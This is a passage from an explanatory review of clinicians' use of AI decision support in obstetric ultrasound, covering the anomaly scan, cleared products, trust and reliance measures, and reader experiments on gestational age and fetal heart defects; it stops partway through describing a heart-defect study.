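# How clinicians use AI decision support in obstetric ultrasound

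## The pregnancy scan, the AI tools and the terms used to study them

AI decision support in obstetric ultrasound is software that analyses ultrasound images of a fetus and gives a result to the clinician who performs or reads the scan. Depending on the product, the result may be a saved image, a measurement, a list of views still to be captured, an estimate of the fetus's age or a warning of a possible defect. The clinician makes the final decision, so a tool that is accurate on its own can still do little good if clinicians ignore its correct results or follow its wrong ones.

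Much of the research on how clinicians use AI decision support in obstetric ultrasound concerns the anomaly scan, the mid-pregnancy ultrasound that checks the fetus for structural abnormalities. In England, the NHS offers the scan between 18 weeks and 20 weeks 6 days of pregnancy and uses it to screen for 11 physical conditions (*20-week screening scan*). The International Society of Ultrasound in Obstetrics and Gynecology (ISUOG, 2022) allows a wider window of about 18 to 24 weeks. Coverage in England was 98.9% (134,904 of 136,420 women) in the last three months of 2024, according to the *Antenatal and newborn screening KPI data*.

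### What happens in an anomaly scan

The sonographer (anyone who performs scans as part of their regular work, whether a radiographer, midwife, nurse or doctor) moves a probe over the woman's abdomen while watching a live grey image. At this stage, the sonographer must find and save the standard planes, which are defined cross-sections of the fetus. Each plane has landmarks that should be visible and others that should not. For the head measurement, ISUOG specifies a cross-section through the thalami, two structures deep in the brain, with the hemispheres symmetrical and the cerebellum out of view. The abdominal plane should show the stomach but not the kidneys. If the fetus is lying awkwardly, finding these planes can be slow or impossible.

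After finding a plane, the sonographer freezes the image and saves it. The English guidance requires images of six sections. Three include measurements of the head, abdomen and femur, and the other three show the back of the brain, the lips and the spine. The sonographer must also assess five views of the heart, including the four-chamber view, but the national programme does not require saved images of these.

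Next come the calipers, electronic markers that the sonographer places on the frozen image. This is biometry, the measurement of the fetal head, abdomen and femur to estimate age and weight. The sonographer can fit an ellipse around the outside of the abdomen, or measure two diameters at right angles and apply a formula from ISUOG:

abdominal circumference = 1.57 × (front-to-back diameter + side-to-side diameter)

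The 1.57 is half of pi. A 2 mm caliper error on one diameter changes the circumference by about 3 mm. That error affects the estimated weight, which ISUOG recommends calculating with the Hadlock formula that combines head circumference, abdominal circumference and femur length.

Sonographers judge whether a fetus is normal partly by using cut-offs. In England, the sonographer refers the woman if the atrium of the lateral ventricle, a fluid space in the fetal brain, measures 10 mm or more, or if a head, abdomen or femur measurement is below the 5th centile. Sonographers judge other criteria by eye. Bowel that looks as bright as bone is a reason for referral, but a cyst in the choroid plexus, a tissue inside the brain's ventricles, is not by itself. No single measurement shows whether the four chambers of the small, fast-beating heart look right.

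The sonographer then has to choose between routine care, a repeat scan and referral. If the fetus's position, the woman's body mass index, fibroids or scarring make the images inadequate, the clinic must offer one repeat scan, completed by 23 weeks. If that scan is also inadequate, the guidance does not require another attempt; the sonographer records the screening as incomplete and tells the woman. If the images are poor and the sonographer also suspects a problem, the guidance requires a second opinion and referral without delay. Under one local NHS Scotland protocol, the sonographer consults a colleague who has been qualified for at least five years before going to medical staff.

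A wrong "normal" is serious because, under England's *20-week screening scan pathway*, the programme's next check is the physical examination of the newborn. Incomplete scans also carry a risk. ISUOG cites studies in which clinicians eventually found abnormalities in 0.5 to 5% of these cases.

In most of radiology, one person acquires the images and a radiologist reads them later from an archive, usually without the patient present. In *From resistance to reliance* (Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues, 2026), most of the 18 radiologists interviewed about AI wanted its output to appear instantly or to be on screen already while they read the examination. An anomaly scan often has no later reading. The person moving the probe also interprets the images, usually in the same visit with the woman present, and in England must discuss any unexpected finding with her that day.

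A sonographer who doubts an AI output can tilt the probe and look again, which a radiologist with a stored image cannot do. But the software receives only what the sonographer captures. If the ultrasound beam never passed through the right part of the heart, neither the sonographer nor the software can assess it. Who acquires and who interprets the images varies by country and clinic, and some of the American products below are for a physician who interprets images that someone else acquired.

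### Why clinics want help

The most often cited UK figure concerns congenital heart disease (CHD), a structural heart defect present before birth. HQIP's *National Congenital Heart Disease Audit* (2022), with data to March 2021, found that clinicians had diagnosed CHD before birth in 52% of infants who needed a heart procedure in their first year. Molly's Missing Views, a campaign for better heart scans, quotes the audit's 2025 edition as giving 52% again and describing a five-year plateau (*Update 52; NICOR Annual CHD Report 2025*, 2025).

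In a newer paper, *Congenital heart disease in England*, Huang, Franklin and colleagues (2026) linked national registers and found that clinicians had detected 63.7% of 11,265 CHD cases before birth, a higher rate than the audit's. The difference probably doesn't reflect progress, because the cases had expected delivery dates in 2018 to 2020 and so are no newer than the audit's. The denominators also differ, since the audit counts infants who reached a procedure, whereas Huang and colleagues also counted live births without one, fetal losses and 1,766 terminations. Parents seldom end a pregnancy over a heart defect unless it has been detected, so including terminations raises the detection rate. Detection also varied widely by defect, reaching 94.2% for hypoplastic left heart syndrome, in which the left side of the heart is severely underdeveloped.

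*Evolving the Era of 5D Ultrasound*, a review by Jost, Kosian and colleagues (2023), gives two reasons why sonographers miss CHD. Sometimes they do not obtain the standard views, and sometimes they obtain the views but misread them. Software that helps with one of these problems may not help with the other.

### Where AI tools enter the scan

Some tools work while the sonographer is still looking for planes. They classify the frames of the live video and save one when it matches a standard plane, so the sonographer does not have to stop to press a button. Smart Fetus, a variant in the review by Jost and colleagues, starts when the sonographer presses freeze, then searches the recorded clip for the right plane and measures it. The sonographer then decides whether the saved frame is good enough, which is easy to check by eye because the landmarks are either in the picture or missing. However,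 the sonographer still has to look at each saved frame, which is part of the work the tool was meant to save.

In automatic biometry, the software draws the ellipse or places the caliper markers, and the sonographer accepts the measurement, adjusts it or measures again. Taksøe-Vester, Bashir and colleagues (2025) suggest in a Danish overview, *Kunstig intelligens og føtalmedicinsk ultralydskanning*, that clinicians review and approve such outlines before using them for further diagnosis. A neat ellipse on a slightly wrong plane is harder to catch than one that strays off the skull. Jost and colleagues report that these algorithms are less accurate when the woman has a high body mass index, contrast is low or the fetus is large. At least the first two conditions also make an outline harder to verify by eye.

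Completeness checks keep a running list of what the sonographer has captured. Innolitics' *Sonio Detect (v3)* (2026), a consultancy's copy of the US regulator's record, describes a product that detects views, identifies the anatomical structures in them and verifies quality criteria. B-Right Views, from the French company BrightHeart (2025), confirms when the sonographer has captured all the recommended heart views. The sonographer decides whether to keep scanning, accept a gap or bring the woman back. Checking the tool's output is fairly simple here too, because B-Right Views supplies example frames and annotated images, according to Innolitics' *BrightHeart View Classifier*. A tick on the list means only that the view is present, and somebody still has to judge whether the heart in it is normal.

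Estimates of age or weight differ in how far a clinician can check them. If the software measures the head, abdomen and femur and applies a published formula, the clinician can inspect every step. Newer tools produce an estimate directly from images. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA clears Butterfly Network's gestational age ultrasound AI tool*, users of Butterfly Network's Gestational Age tool enter the height of the uterus, apply gel and make guided "blind" sweeps across the abdomen. They get an estimate in under two minutes without capturing, interpreting or measuring an image. With no measurements to inspect, the clinician can only compare the estimate with other evidence, such as the last menstrual period or an earlier scan, and decide which date to use. The same is true of Delivery Date AI, which predicts a delivery date from standard ultrasound images alone, according to Contemporary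 OB/GYN's *Ultrasound AI receives De Novo clearance for predictive delivery date technology* (2026).

Disease flags come closest to a diagnosis. Sonio Suspect identifies and characterises abnormal findings during or after the examination, and its 2025 record, which Innolitics also reproduces, warns against basing a patient's management on the software's analysis alone. *BrightHeart gains FDA Clearance for real-time AI analysis tool*, in Medical Economics, reports that BrightHeart's heart-defect software can run during the scan on a tablet beside the ultrasound machine. A clinician who sees a flag can look again, ask a colleague, refer the woman or dismiss it. The flag points to something in the image, so the clinician can at least examine that spot, though recognising a subtle defect still takes skill even with the prompt. If there is no flag, the clinician would have to do the whole assessment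 unaided to check that nothing was missed.

Similar software can also give a second review after the woman has left. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes BrightHeart's Fetal EchoScan as an adjunct that detects suspicious heart findings for further review by a qualified physician. The clinician then has to decide whether to call the woman back, and can check the software's output only against the stored images. English clinics are not required to store any heart views, and without them the heart cannot be reviewed later.

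### Products cleared in 2025 and 2026

Most products reach the American market after the FDA finds them "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. The FDA cleared the third version of Sonio Detect this way in March (FDA, 2026) and Sonio Suspect in June (FDA, 2026). Delivery Date AI took the De Novo route, which is meant for new kinds of device. The European equivalent is the CE mark. BrightHeart's *Product Regulatory Information* lists its products in the United States and Europe. Innolitics (2025) reproduces the clearance of BioticsAI, and *FDA Clears AI-Powered Ultrasound Tool That Determines Gestational Age in Minutes* (Hall, 2026) covers the clearance of Butterfly's tool.

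| Product | Function | Authorisation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-Right Views | Completeness check of heart views | FDA, May and June 2025; later version has a CE mark | BrightHeart; Innolitics |
| BioticsAI | Checks of views, structures and image quality | FDA, 22 December 2025 | Innolitics |
| B-Right Screen | Flags signs of CHD | FDA, on a submission of November 2025; CE mark | BrightHeart |
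| Delivery Date AI | Predicts delivery date from images | FDA De Novo, 2 March 2026 | Contemporary OB/GYN |
| Sonio Detect v3 | Detects views and structures, checks quality | FDA, 16 March 2026 | FDA |
| Gestational Age | Estimates age from blind sweeps, 16 to 37 weeks | FDA, reported 30 March 2026 | Hall |
| Sonio Suspect | Flags abnormal findings | FDA, 4 June 2026 | FDA |

B-Right Screen has the same clearance number as version 1.2 of Fetal EchoScan in the FDA letter, so they are the same device under two names. Euronews (2026) reported that BioticsAI flags problems such as heart or limb defects, but the FDA cleared it under the regulation it used for Sonio Detect. Sonio Suspect and Fetal EchoScan, which do flag disease, fall under a different regulation, whose title refers to lesions suspicious of cancer. This suggests that BioticsAI is cleared to check views and quality.

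Clearance also provides little information about clinicians' decisions. The only clinical evidence for BrightHeart's view classifier was bench testing on 2,290 images and frames from 579 examinations. For its defect software, BrightHeart (2026) reports 98.7% sensitivity (the share of affected cases flagged) and 97.7% specificity (the share of unaffected cases left unflagged) in a study of 877 examinations, excluding the few with inconclusive results. Those figures come from comparing the software alone with an expert cardiologist's reading. A sonographer who dismisses a third of the correct flags would benefit much less from the software.

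### Trust, reliance and how they go wrong

Trust is a clinician's attitude that the AI will help in an uncertain situation, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Chupetlovska and colleagues use a definition that adds a willingness to be vulnerable, meaning that the clinician stands to lose something if the AI does not help. A sonographer expresses trust when she agrees on a questionnaire that the software would help her find the heart views in a restless fetus, even if she has never used it.

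Reliance is how far the AI's output changes what the clinician decides, and researchers measure it from behaviour. Suppose a sonographer estimates a fetus's age at 20 weeks, sees an AI estimate of 21 weeks and settles on 20 weeks and 4 days. She has partly relied on the AI, and researchers have formulas to calculate how much. Reliance does not always match trust. A sonographer may give the software a low trust score on a questionnaire and still accept all its measurements because the clinic is running late.

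Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is better than one's own judgement and not following it when it is worse. Automation bias is accepting an output that one should have rejected. For example, the software marks the four-chamber view as complete, and the sonographer moves on although a shadow hides the wall between the chambers. Algorithm aversion is rejecting an output that one should have accepted, as when a sonographer dismisses a correct heart-defect flag as an image artefact. Chupetlovska and colleagues use the broader term under-reliance, which leaves open whether dislike of the AI is the cause.

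Trust calibration means matching one's trust in an AI to its accuracy in the case at hand. A well-calibrated sonographer might accept an automatic head measurement on a sharp image and redo it by hand when the skull outline is faint. Knowing the AI's average accuracy is not enough for this, because a tool that is right 95% of the time may be right far less often on the blurred images where the sonographer most wants help.

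A simple count of how often clinicians agree with the software does not reveal any of these failures. A clinician who accepts nearly every output of a very good tool may be behaving sensibly. To judge this, a researcher needs the correct answer, but after a routine scan they may not know it until the baby is born. This is a major reason to use a reader study, an experiment in which clinicians judge stored images with and without AI, away from the patient. The answers are known in advance, and the researcher can include cases that the AI gets wrong. However, the setting is less realistic because the clinicians cannot move the probe and have no patient waiting or clinic list to finish.

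The final diagnosis alone doesn't show whether a clinician should have rejected the software's advice. If a defect was invisible in the image, a clinician who accepted the software's all-clear was unlucky rather than biased. A study that scores decisions only against the final diagnosis will count some of these cases as automation bias.

### Kinds of explanation

Some tools include an explanation, which is information about why the AI gave its output. Explanations are meant to help clinicians tell good outputs from bad ones.

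- A heatmap colours the parts of the image that most influenced the output.
- A confidence score is a number, such as 92%, for how likely the output is to be correct by the model's own calculation.
- A similar example is a past image with a known answer that resembles the one on screen.
- A named feature is a reason in anatomical terms, for instance that the stomach is not visible in an abdominal plane.

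Heatmaps are the most common type of explanation in research on recognising fetal planes. In *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification*, Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Günalp (2026) counted heatmaps in 48 of 78 studies, methods built on named concepts in six, and examples in four. They warn that a heatmap can satisfy a clinician and still fail a basic test, in which researchers scramble the model's internal settings and see whether the map changes. If the map barely changes, it was not showing how the model reached its answer. A heatmap also leaves the clinician to work out what is wrong with the highlighted area. Taksøe-Vester and colleagues describe named landmarks as a newer approach that can show the clinician why an image is inadequate, which a sonographer can act on by moving the probe.

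Confidence scores have a calibration problem separate from the clinician's. A model is calibrated if about 92% of the outputs it scores at 92% are correct. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Günalp note that a score of 0.98 may go with an accuracy below 0.80 on images unlike those the model was trained on. A sonographer who trusted the AI as much as its score suggested would then trust it too much. Experiments with clinicians are needed to test whether explanations of any kind improve their decisions, but by the same count only four of the 78 studies offered evidence from users.

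## Reader experiments on estimating gestational age

Gestational age suits a reader study because the answer is a number. Researchers can calculate how far a clinician moved towards the AI's estimate and check against the fetus's recorded true age whether the change made the clinician's estimate more accurate. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, used this approach to separate the effect of an AI estimate from the effect of the explanation that comes with it. They expected explanations to increase clinicians' trust in the AI, which would lead them to rely on it more and estimate age more accurately.

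### Three stages with the same 65 images

Ten UK clinicians took part. Nine had the job title of sonographer, and one was an obstetric registrar, a doctor training in the specialty. Seven performed obstetric scans daily. The participants worked online, with no patient present, and estimated gestational age from still images of the fetal head.

1. In stage 1, the clinicians saw only the image. They estimated the age, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and marked the regions and features they had used.
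2. In stage 2, at least 24 hours later, they also saw the AI's estimate, which was a range of about two weeks, such as 18 to 20 weeks.
3. In stage 3, after another gap of at least 24 hours, they saw the same AI estimates with explanations.

The fetuses' ages ran fairly evenly from 13 to 42 weeks, so only about one image in ten was from the weeks of the anomaly scan. The images came from INTERBIO-21st, an international study that included women at high risk of poor fetal growth because of malnutrition or infection. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues had trained the model on scans of healthy women. The supplement to their paper, *The Human Factor in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, gives the model's average error as 9.4 days on the 65 images and 7.7 days on INTERBIO-21st as a whole. By chance, the 65 images were harder for the model than the full set, so the clinicians probably had more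 AI mistakes to catch.

### How the model compares parts of images

The model is adapted from ProtoPNet (prototypical part network). It divides the head image into a 7 by 7 grid and converts each of the 49 patches into 128 numbers that describe its appearance. It also holds a set of prototypes, each a list of 128 numbers. During training, the software matches each prototype to a patch of a training image so that a clinician can see what the prototype represents.

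For every prototype, the model calculates the distance to each of the 49 patches and turns the shortest distance into a similarity score. For each of 13 age ranges, it then multiplies every prototype's score by that prototype's weight for the range and adds up the results. The range with the highest total is its estimate. For example, if one patch of a new image closely resembles a prototype from a 30-week fetus, and that prototype has a large weight for 30 to 32 weeks, the total for that range goes up.

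The similarity scores are therefore part of the calculation, which is not true of every heatmap. But the clinicians saw only some of the scores. Nicolson and colleagues started with 65 prototypes, removed weak connections until 34 were left, and displayed the four that contributed most to each estimate. On average, these four accounted for 78.5% of the model's output, compared with 43.1% if the researchers had kept all the connections.

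*Clinically Validating Explanations for Fetal Brain Ultrasound* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2022), a poster about an earlier pilot, describes the screen. Each prototype has its own row, with a heatmap and a box on the training image at left, and a heatmap and a box on the new image at right. In the written instructions for the main experiment, the researchers summarized this as "this looks like that" and deliberately left the clinicians to decide what to do with the information. The rows do not name the feature that the two patches share, so a clinician has to work out whether the match comes from the shape of the skull, a structure in the brain or an unhelpful shadow.

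### Errors fell, but trust did not rise

| Average across the ten clinicians | Image alone | With AI estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in estimated age | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Estimates inside the AI's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Confidence in own estimate (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | not applicable | 3.30 | 3.00 |

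The AI estimate reduced clinicians' average error by a third, a change that chance is unlikely to explain (p = 0.008). Adding explanations reduced it by another 1.4 days, which could easily be chance (p = 0.6). On these images, the average error of clinicians who used the AI with explanations was still about five days larger than the model's own error of 9.4 days.

Still, copying the model's estimates isn't a good policy. The standard deviation of its error was 14.4 days, larger than the average error, which suggests that most of its estimates were close and a few were badly wrong. In a clinic, a sonographer would need to catch those few. Explanations ought to be most useful in those cases, but Nicolson and colleagues found no clear sign that they were.

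The clinicians may not have studied the explanations closely. They averaged 17.2 seconds per image in stage 2 and 19.6 seconds in stage 3, although the stage 3 screen had four rows of comparisons. Practice may have shortened the rest of the task, so they could have spent more than the 2.4-second difference reading the explanations.

Self-reported trust, if anything, fell after the explanations. Agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.50 to 3.10 (p = 0.084), but no single trust question showed a statistically significant change. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the explanations did not match how clinicians judge gestational age. Sonographers work with landmarks and measurements, and none of the ten had ever used heatmaps to analyse images.

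Confidence rose, but the evidence for this is weaker than the reported p-value suggests. Nicolson and colleagues report a p-value far below 0.001 for the increase between stages 1 and 2. With ten pairs of values, their test cannot give a p-value below about 0.002, so they must have counted ratings of individual images as separate observations. Sixty-five ratings from one person are less informative than ratings from 65 people. Nicolson and colleagues also note that some clinicians may have felt more confident in stage 3 simply because they were doing the task for the third time.

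The clinicians became less comfortable with the idea of using machine learning to estimate gestational age in their own practice, with their agreement score falling from 4.30 to 3.50 (p = 0.046). The article gives 4.30 as the score at the start of the study, but the supplementary tables label it as the score after stage 2. If the tables are right, the fall happened after the clinicians had already used the AI estimates, and the explanations would be the most likely cause.

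The supplement also splits the clinicians into the four who said the explanations were helpful and the six who did not. Willingness fell from 4.50 to 3.00 among the four, and from 4.17 to 3.83 among the six. It is odd that willingness fell more among those who said the explanations were helpful, but with four people, a couple of changed answers can produce a gap like this.

Explanations increased trust in a skin cancer experiment with a similar sequence of stages. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) reports that clinicians' average trust scores rose from about 6.7 with plain AI to just under 7 with explanations. Those explanations were meant to resemble a dermatologist's reasoning, which fits the idea that a mismatch caused the trouble in the ultrasound experiment. But trust also depended on whether the clinician already agreed with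 the AI's diagnosis, so it offers little protection when both are wrong.

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Heatmaps and similar methods tended to improve clinicians' opinions of the AI, but their effect on decisions was less clear. In several studies, examples and named concepts were associated with improvements in both. The gestational age model combined examples with heatmaps and did not clearly produce either benefit, so the type of explanation may matter less than whether a clinician can make sense of it. Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence methodologically fragile. They rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, and Nicolson and colleagues had exactly ten.

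### Weight of advice

Agreement with the AI is a crude measure of reliance, because a clinician may have reached the same answer without help. Nicolson and colleagues therefore also calculated the weight of advice, which measures how far a clinician moved towards the AI as a share of the distance available:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (AI estimate − initial estimate)

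If a clinician estimates 200 days, sees an AI estimate of 180 and settles on 187, the calculation is (187 − 200) ÷ (180 − 200) = −13 ÷ −20 = 0.65. A value of 0 means that she kept her original estimate, 0.5 that she moved halfway to the AI estimate, and 1 that she adopted it. The value is negative if she moved away from the AI estimate and above 1 if she went past it.

The average in stage 2 also happened to be 0.65. With explanations it was 0.71, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.58). Nicolson and colleagues excluded images on which the clinician's initial estimate was less than a week from the AI's. Because the AI gave ranges of about two weeks, they considered the clinician to be already in agreement with it on those images. Excluding them also avoids dividing by a number close to zero, which would turn a small change in the clinician's estimate into a very large weight.

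The formula does not include the fetus's true age, so the clinician's weight of advice in the example is 0.65 whether the fetus was 180 or 200 days old. She should have moved further toward the AI's estimate if the true age was 180 days, and kept her original estimate if it was 200.

### Appropriate reliance, and how it can still be wrong

Nicolson and colleagues devised a second measure that takes the true gestational age into account. For each image, they checked whether the AI's estimate was closer to the true age than the clinician's initial estimate was, and whether the clinician's later estimate was closer to the AI's than her initial one had been. Any movement towards the AI's estimate counts as following it. Reliance is appropriate when the clinician follows an AI estimate that is better than her initial one, or doesn't follow one that is worse. Failing to follow a better estimate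 is under-reliance, and following a worse one is over-reliance.

This avoids an arbitrary cutoff, in days, for counting an estimate as incorrect. However, the measure shows only whether the AI's relative accuracy justified moving, and Nicolson and colleagues state explicitly that it does not assess whether the estimate improved. The invented cases below all concern a fetus whose true age is 190 days.

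| Initial estimate | AI estimate | Final estimate | Change in error | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 188 | 199 | 10 to 9 days | Appropriate reliance |
| 200 | 181 | 178 | 10 to 12 days | Appropriate reliance |
| 170 | 215 | 170 | 20 to 20 days | Appropriate reliance |
| 200 | 188 | 200 | 10 to 10 days | Under-reliance |
| 170 | 215 | 185 | 20 to 5 days | Over-reliance |

In the first case, the clinician changes her estimate by one day, ignoring most of a good correction. In the second, she overshoots and ends up further from the truth than where she started. In the third, she is right to reject the AI's estimate, but her own is still almost three weeks off. In the last, she cuts her error by 15 days but still counts as over-relying on the AI. Her estimate was too low and the AI's was too high, so a compromise was better than either. Averaging two independent opinions often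 helps in this way, but the measure counts it as over-reliance whenever the AI's estimate is the worse of the two.

By this measure, the clinicians relied on the AI appropriately for 65.8% of images in stage 2 and 69.2% in stage 3, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.3). Under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance in stage 3. A clinician can over-rely only on images where the AI is less accurate than she is, and there were probably far fewer of those because the model was much more accurate than the clinicians overall. The higher rate of under-reliance therefore may not mean that they were reluctant to take advice. The model's accuracy also means that someone who copied it without thinking could get a high score for appropriate reliance.

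The experiment is a weak test of automation bias because the AI's errors were not introduced deliberately and the clinicians found the task very hard. *Risks of automation in medicine* (Fournel, Feragen and Tolsgaard, 2026), a review with obstetrics as its main example, describes two experiments from other fields that tested it more directly. In one, 457 clinicians diagnosed written cases. Their accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they saw output from a biased model, and adding explanations raised it only to 64%. In the other, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms, 12 of them with an incorrect AI suggestion. Even the very experienced radiologists gave correct ratings 82% of the time when the AI was right and 45% when it was wrong. In one reader experiment on fetal hearts, explanations made diagnosis worse.

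### Ten clinicians, very different responses

The average change of 1.4 days between stages 2 and 3 poorly describes what happened to most of the ten readers. Six improved with explanations and four got worse, with individual changes ranging from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse.

Two clinicians stayed within the AI's range on every image in both stages, so there was little for the explanations to change. Another clinician's agreement rose from 49% to 98%, and their average error fell by 7.1 days. This clinician wrote that seeing which area the model had used "improved my level of trust and understanding". Nicolson and colleagues had expected this response from the group.

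Another clinician also improved by 7.1 days but agreed with the AI on only 37% of images, up from 29%. The clinician wrote that the explanations suggested where to look but were sometimes "completely off". They seem to have used the explanations as hints about useful anatomy while still making independent estimates. The improvement could also have come from practice.

One of the clinicians who got worse had agreed with the AI on 97% of images before the explanations and on 69% with them. This clinician wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", and so stopped revealing its predictions. One of the ten clinicians may therefore have been working without the AI for at least part of stage 3. The clinician whose error grew most, by 4.6 days, made no criticisms and found it interesting to see how the AI had reached its estimate.

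Several complaints were about the content of the explanations. One clinician could not understand why some explanations referred to completely different gestations. Another noticed that the boxes sometimes covered the back of the skull and sometimes the front, although the head in the new image was in a different position. A third thought the explanations were unnecessary because proof that the algorithm was accurate would be enough.

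To see whether they could identify in advance which clinicians would benefit, Nicolson and colleagues tested nearly 50 factors, including age, years of experience, frequency of scanning, familiarity with heatmaps and earlier opinions of AI. Only three showed a significant link with the change in error, and all three were clinicians' opinions of the explanations, given after using them. Errors tended to fall among clinicians who said the explanations had helped (r = −0.74, p = 0.014).

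This is weak evidence that no predictor exists. With ten people, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.63 in either direction to reach significance, so a moderate effect of experience would have gone unnoticed. The link with perceived helpfulness is more interesting, because earlier research on doctors' prescribing found no match between what people said about explanations and what they did. If later studies confirm the link, a clinic could let sonographers try the explanations and then ask whether to keep them on, but it could not pick the right people beforehand.

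Nicolson and colleagues prefer to look for explanations that work similarly for everyone, for instance by linking them to diagnostic guidelines or training clinicians to read them. They also question an assumption they find in the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to interpret the output correctly, taking into account the available interpretation tools. An explanation that satisfies such a rule may still make some users less accurate.

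The earlier pilot shows how misleading results from a single reader can be. Its one clinician's average error fell from 23.3 days to 9.2 with AI estimates, and by a further 0.8 days with explanations. Nicolson and colleagues hoped at that point to recruit 30 sonographers, but ten took part. These ten started from almost the same error and gained only about half as much from the AI.

### How far the results reach

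Sonographers normally estimate gestational age from biometry rather than from how the fetal head looks. Nicolson and colleagues acknowledge that the clinicians were not experts in this task, because no such experts exist. The clinicians' unaided error of more than three weeks is therefore weak evidence of their accuracy in ordinary work. As a rough comparison, Fournel and colleagues cite research on automatic age estimation with average errors of 1.45 to 7.73 days, even on images that the software had outlined poorly.

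The clinicians may have relied on the AI more than they would if it contradicted a careful measurement, because people who know they are bad at a task have good reason to take advice. One clinician wrote that they would feel more confident scanning in real time and using the width of the cerebellum as a guide, but the experiment allowed neither. The exercise was online, with no probe, measurements, earlier scan or date of last menstrual period to consult, so it is hard to accept Nicolson and colleagues' description of their design as close to a real clinical scenario.

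The fixed order of the stages is a further problem. Every clinician saw the image alone first, then the AI estimate, then the explanation, and no group repeated the images without AI. Some of the improvement could therefore come from practice or from a second look at a careless first guess. Practice alone is unlikely to explain why agreement with the AI doubled between stages 1 and 2, but it could plausibly explain the 1.4-day improvement between stages 2 and 3. By stage 3, the clinicians had also seen the AI's estimates for the same 65 images at least a day earlier, so they may have formed an opinion of the tool before seeing any explanation.

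Nicolson and colleagues compared errors, agreement, weight of advice and the change in appropriate reliance between stages using tests meant for two separate groups of people, although the same ten clinicians completed every stage. Such tests treat the usual differences between clinicians as noise and can miss a real change. A paired test, which uses each clinician's own change, gives a p-value of about 0.35 for the effect of explanations on the ten individual changes in error that the paper lists, so the result remains non-significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse. This interval includes a benefit more than half as large as that of the AI estimate itself, so the result does not show that explanations have no effect on accuracy.

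### Danish trials of weight estimates and blood-flow images

Two Danish trials use tasks closer to daily practice and have far higher recruitment targets for clinicians, but both still rely on stored images or written cases. Neither trial's registry entry includes results.

The larger one, *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Fetal Growth Estimates* (2026, registration number NCT07401368), concerns fetal weight. Rigshospitalet, a hospital in Copenhagen, plans to give 308 clinicians anonymised cases with two weight estimates, one from an AI model and one from the conventional Hadlock formula. The clinicians will choose the estimate they find more reliable, rate their confidence and say whether they would recommend a follow-up scan. About half, chosen at random, will first receive information about the AI's performance, and none will know that there are two versions of the questionnaire. The registry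 entry dates from February 2026, when recruitment had not begun, and lists December 2028 as the completion date.

The main outcome is how often clinicians choose the AI estimate. This measures preference, and a rise would be an improvement only if the AI was more accurate for those fetuses. Whether clinicians recommend a follow-up scan is closer to a decision that affects the woman.

It is also unclear how specific the extra information will be to each case. The official title and the summary refer to uncertainty, but the description of the intervention mentions only the model's overall performance. Overall performance alone would do little to help clinicians decide how much to trust the model in a given case.

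Some models can already provide information about the individual case. *Fetal gestational age estimation using artificial intelligence on non-targeted ultrasound images*, by Benson, Walton and colleagues, describes a model that estimates age from any fetal image and adds an uncertainty value based on image quality. The model was trained on more than two million images from 78,531 pregnancies. Clinicians may not act on such a value, however. In the melanoma experiment, clinicians could see the AI's confidence, but their average trust was almost identical for high-confidence and low-confidence predictions (6.95 and 6.96).

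The other trial, Rigshospitalet's *Human-AI Collaborative Intelligence for Improving Fetal Flow Management* (NCT06371859), deals with Doppler ultrasound measurements of blood flow in the umbilical artery and an artery of the fetal brain. Clinicians use these measurements to look for fetal anaemia and a failing placenta. The sonographer places a small marker called a gate on the vessel, and the machine plots the speed of the blood at that point over several heartbeats. A badly placed gate can give a misleading plot.

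Ninety-two clinicians are due to assess 40 images each. On half of the images they place the gate, and on the other half they judge whether the plot is good enough to guide treatment. For 46 of the clinicians, the AI suggests gate positions and gives feedback on quality with explanations, while the other 46 work alone. The set has 1,840 different images, exactly enough for each to appear once with AI and once without. Two fetal medicine sonographers check the answers. The trial was due to finish in December 2025, but its entry still lists it as enrolling.

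This design avoids two weaknesses of the gestational age experiment, because it has a group that never sees the AI and uses a task that clinicians actually perform. But it has no group that receives the AI's suggestions without an explanation. If the assisted clinicians do better, researchers will not be able to tell whether the explanations helped. The same problem arises when they compare novices who receive explained feedback with novices who receive none.

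## Reader experiments on detecting heart defects

A clinician estimating gestational age can adjust her estimate partway towards the AI's. With a suspected heart defect, she usually has to decide whether to refer the woman, so following a wrong output can turn a correct decision into a missed defect or a needless referral. Day, Mathew and colleagues (2024) measured how wrong outputs affected clinicians' accuracy, and whether a confidence score or a heatmap reduced the effect, in *Interaction between clinicians and artificial intelligence to detect fetal atrioventricular septal defects*.

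Day and colleagues studied one form of congenital heart disease, atrioventricular septal defect (AVSD). In AVSD, the centre of the heart has not formed properly, which leaves a hole between the left and right sides and, in most cases, one shared valve where there should be two. The defect is visible in the four-chamber view but can be subtle. They cite an estimate that UK screening detects 69.2% of cases at the anomaly scan, and 79.4% when first-trimester scans are counted too. Detection before birth matters partly because AVSD is strongly associated with chromosomal disorders.

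### Four versions of the same 500 images

The researchers built their model, a standard image-recognition network, with 121,130 four-chamber images from 173 scans. For the experiment they chose 500 images that they had not used to train it, half of them normal and half showing AVSD. Ten clinicians from a specialist fetal cardiology centre in London took part. Two were consultants, five were sonographers with an average of 14 years in fetal ultrasound, and three were trainee doctors with less than a year in fetal cardiology. Each classified every image as normal or AVSD in four conditions:

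1. The image alone.
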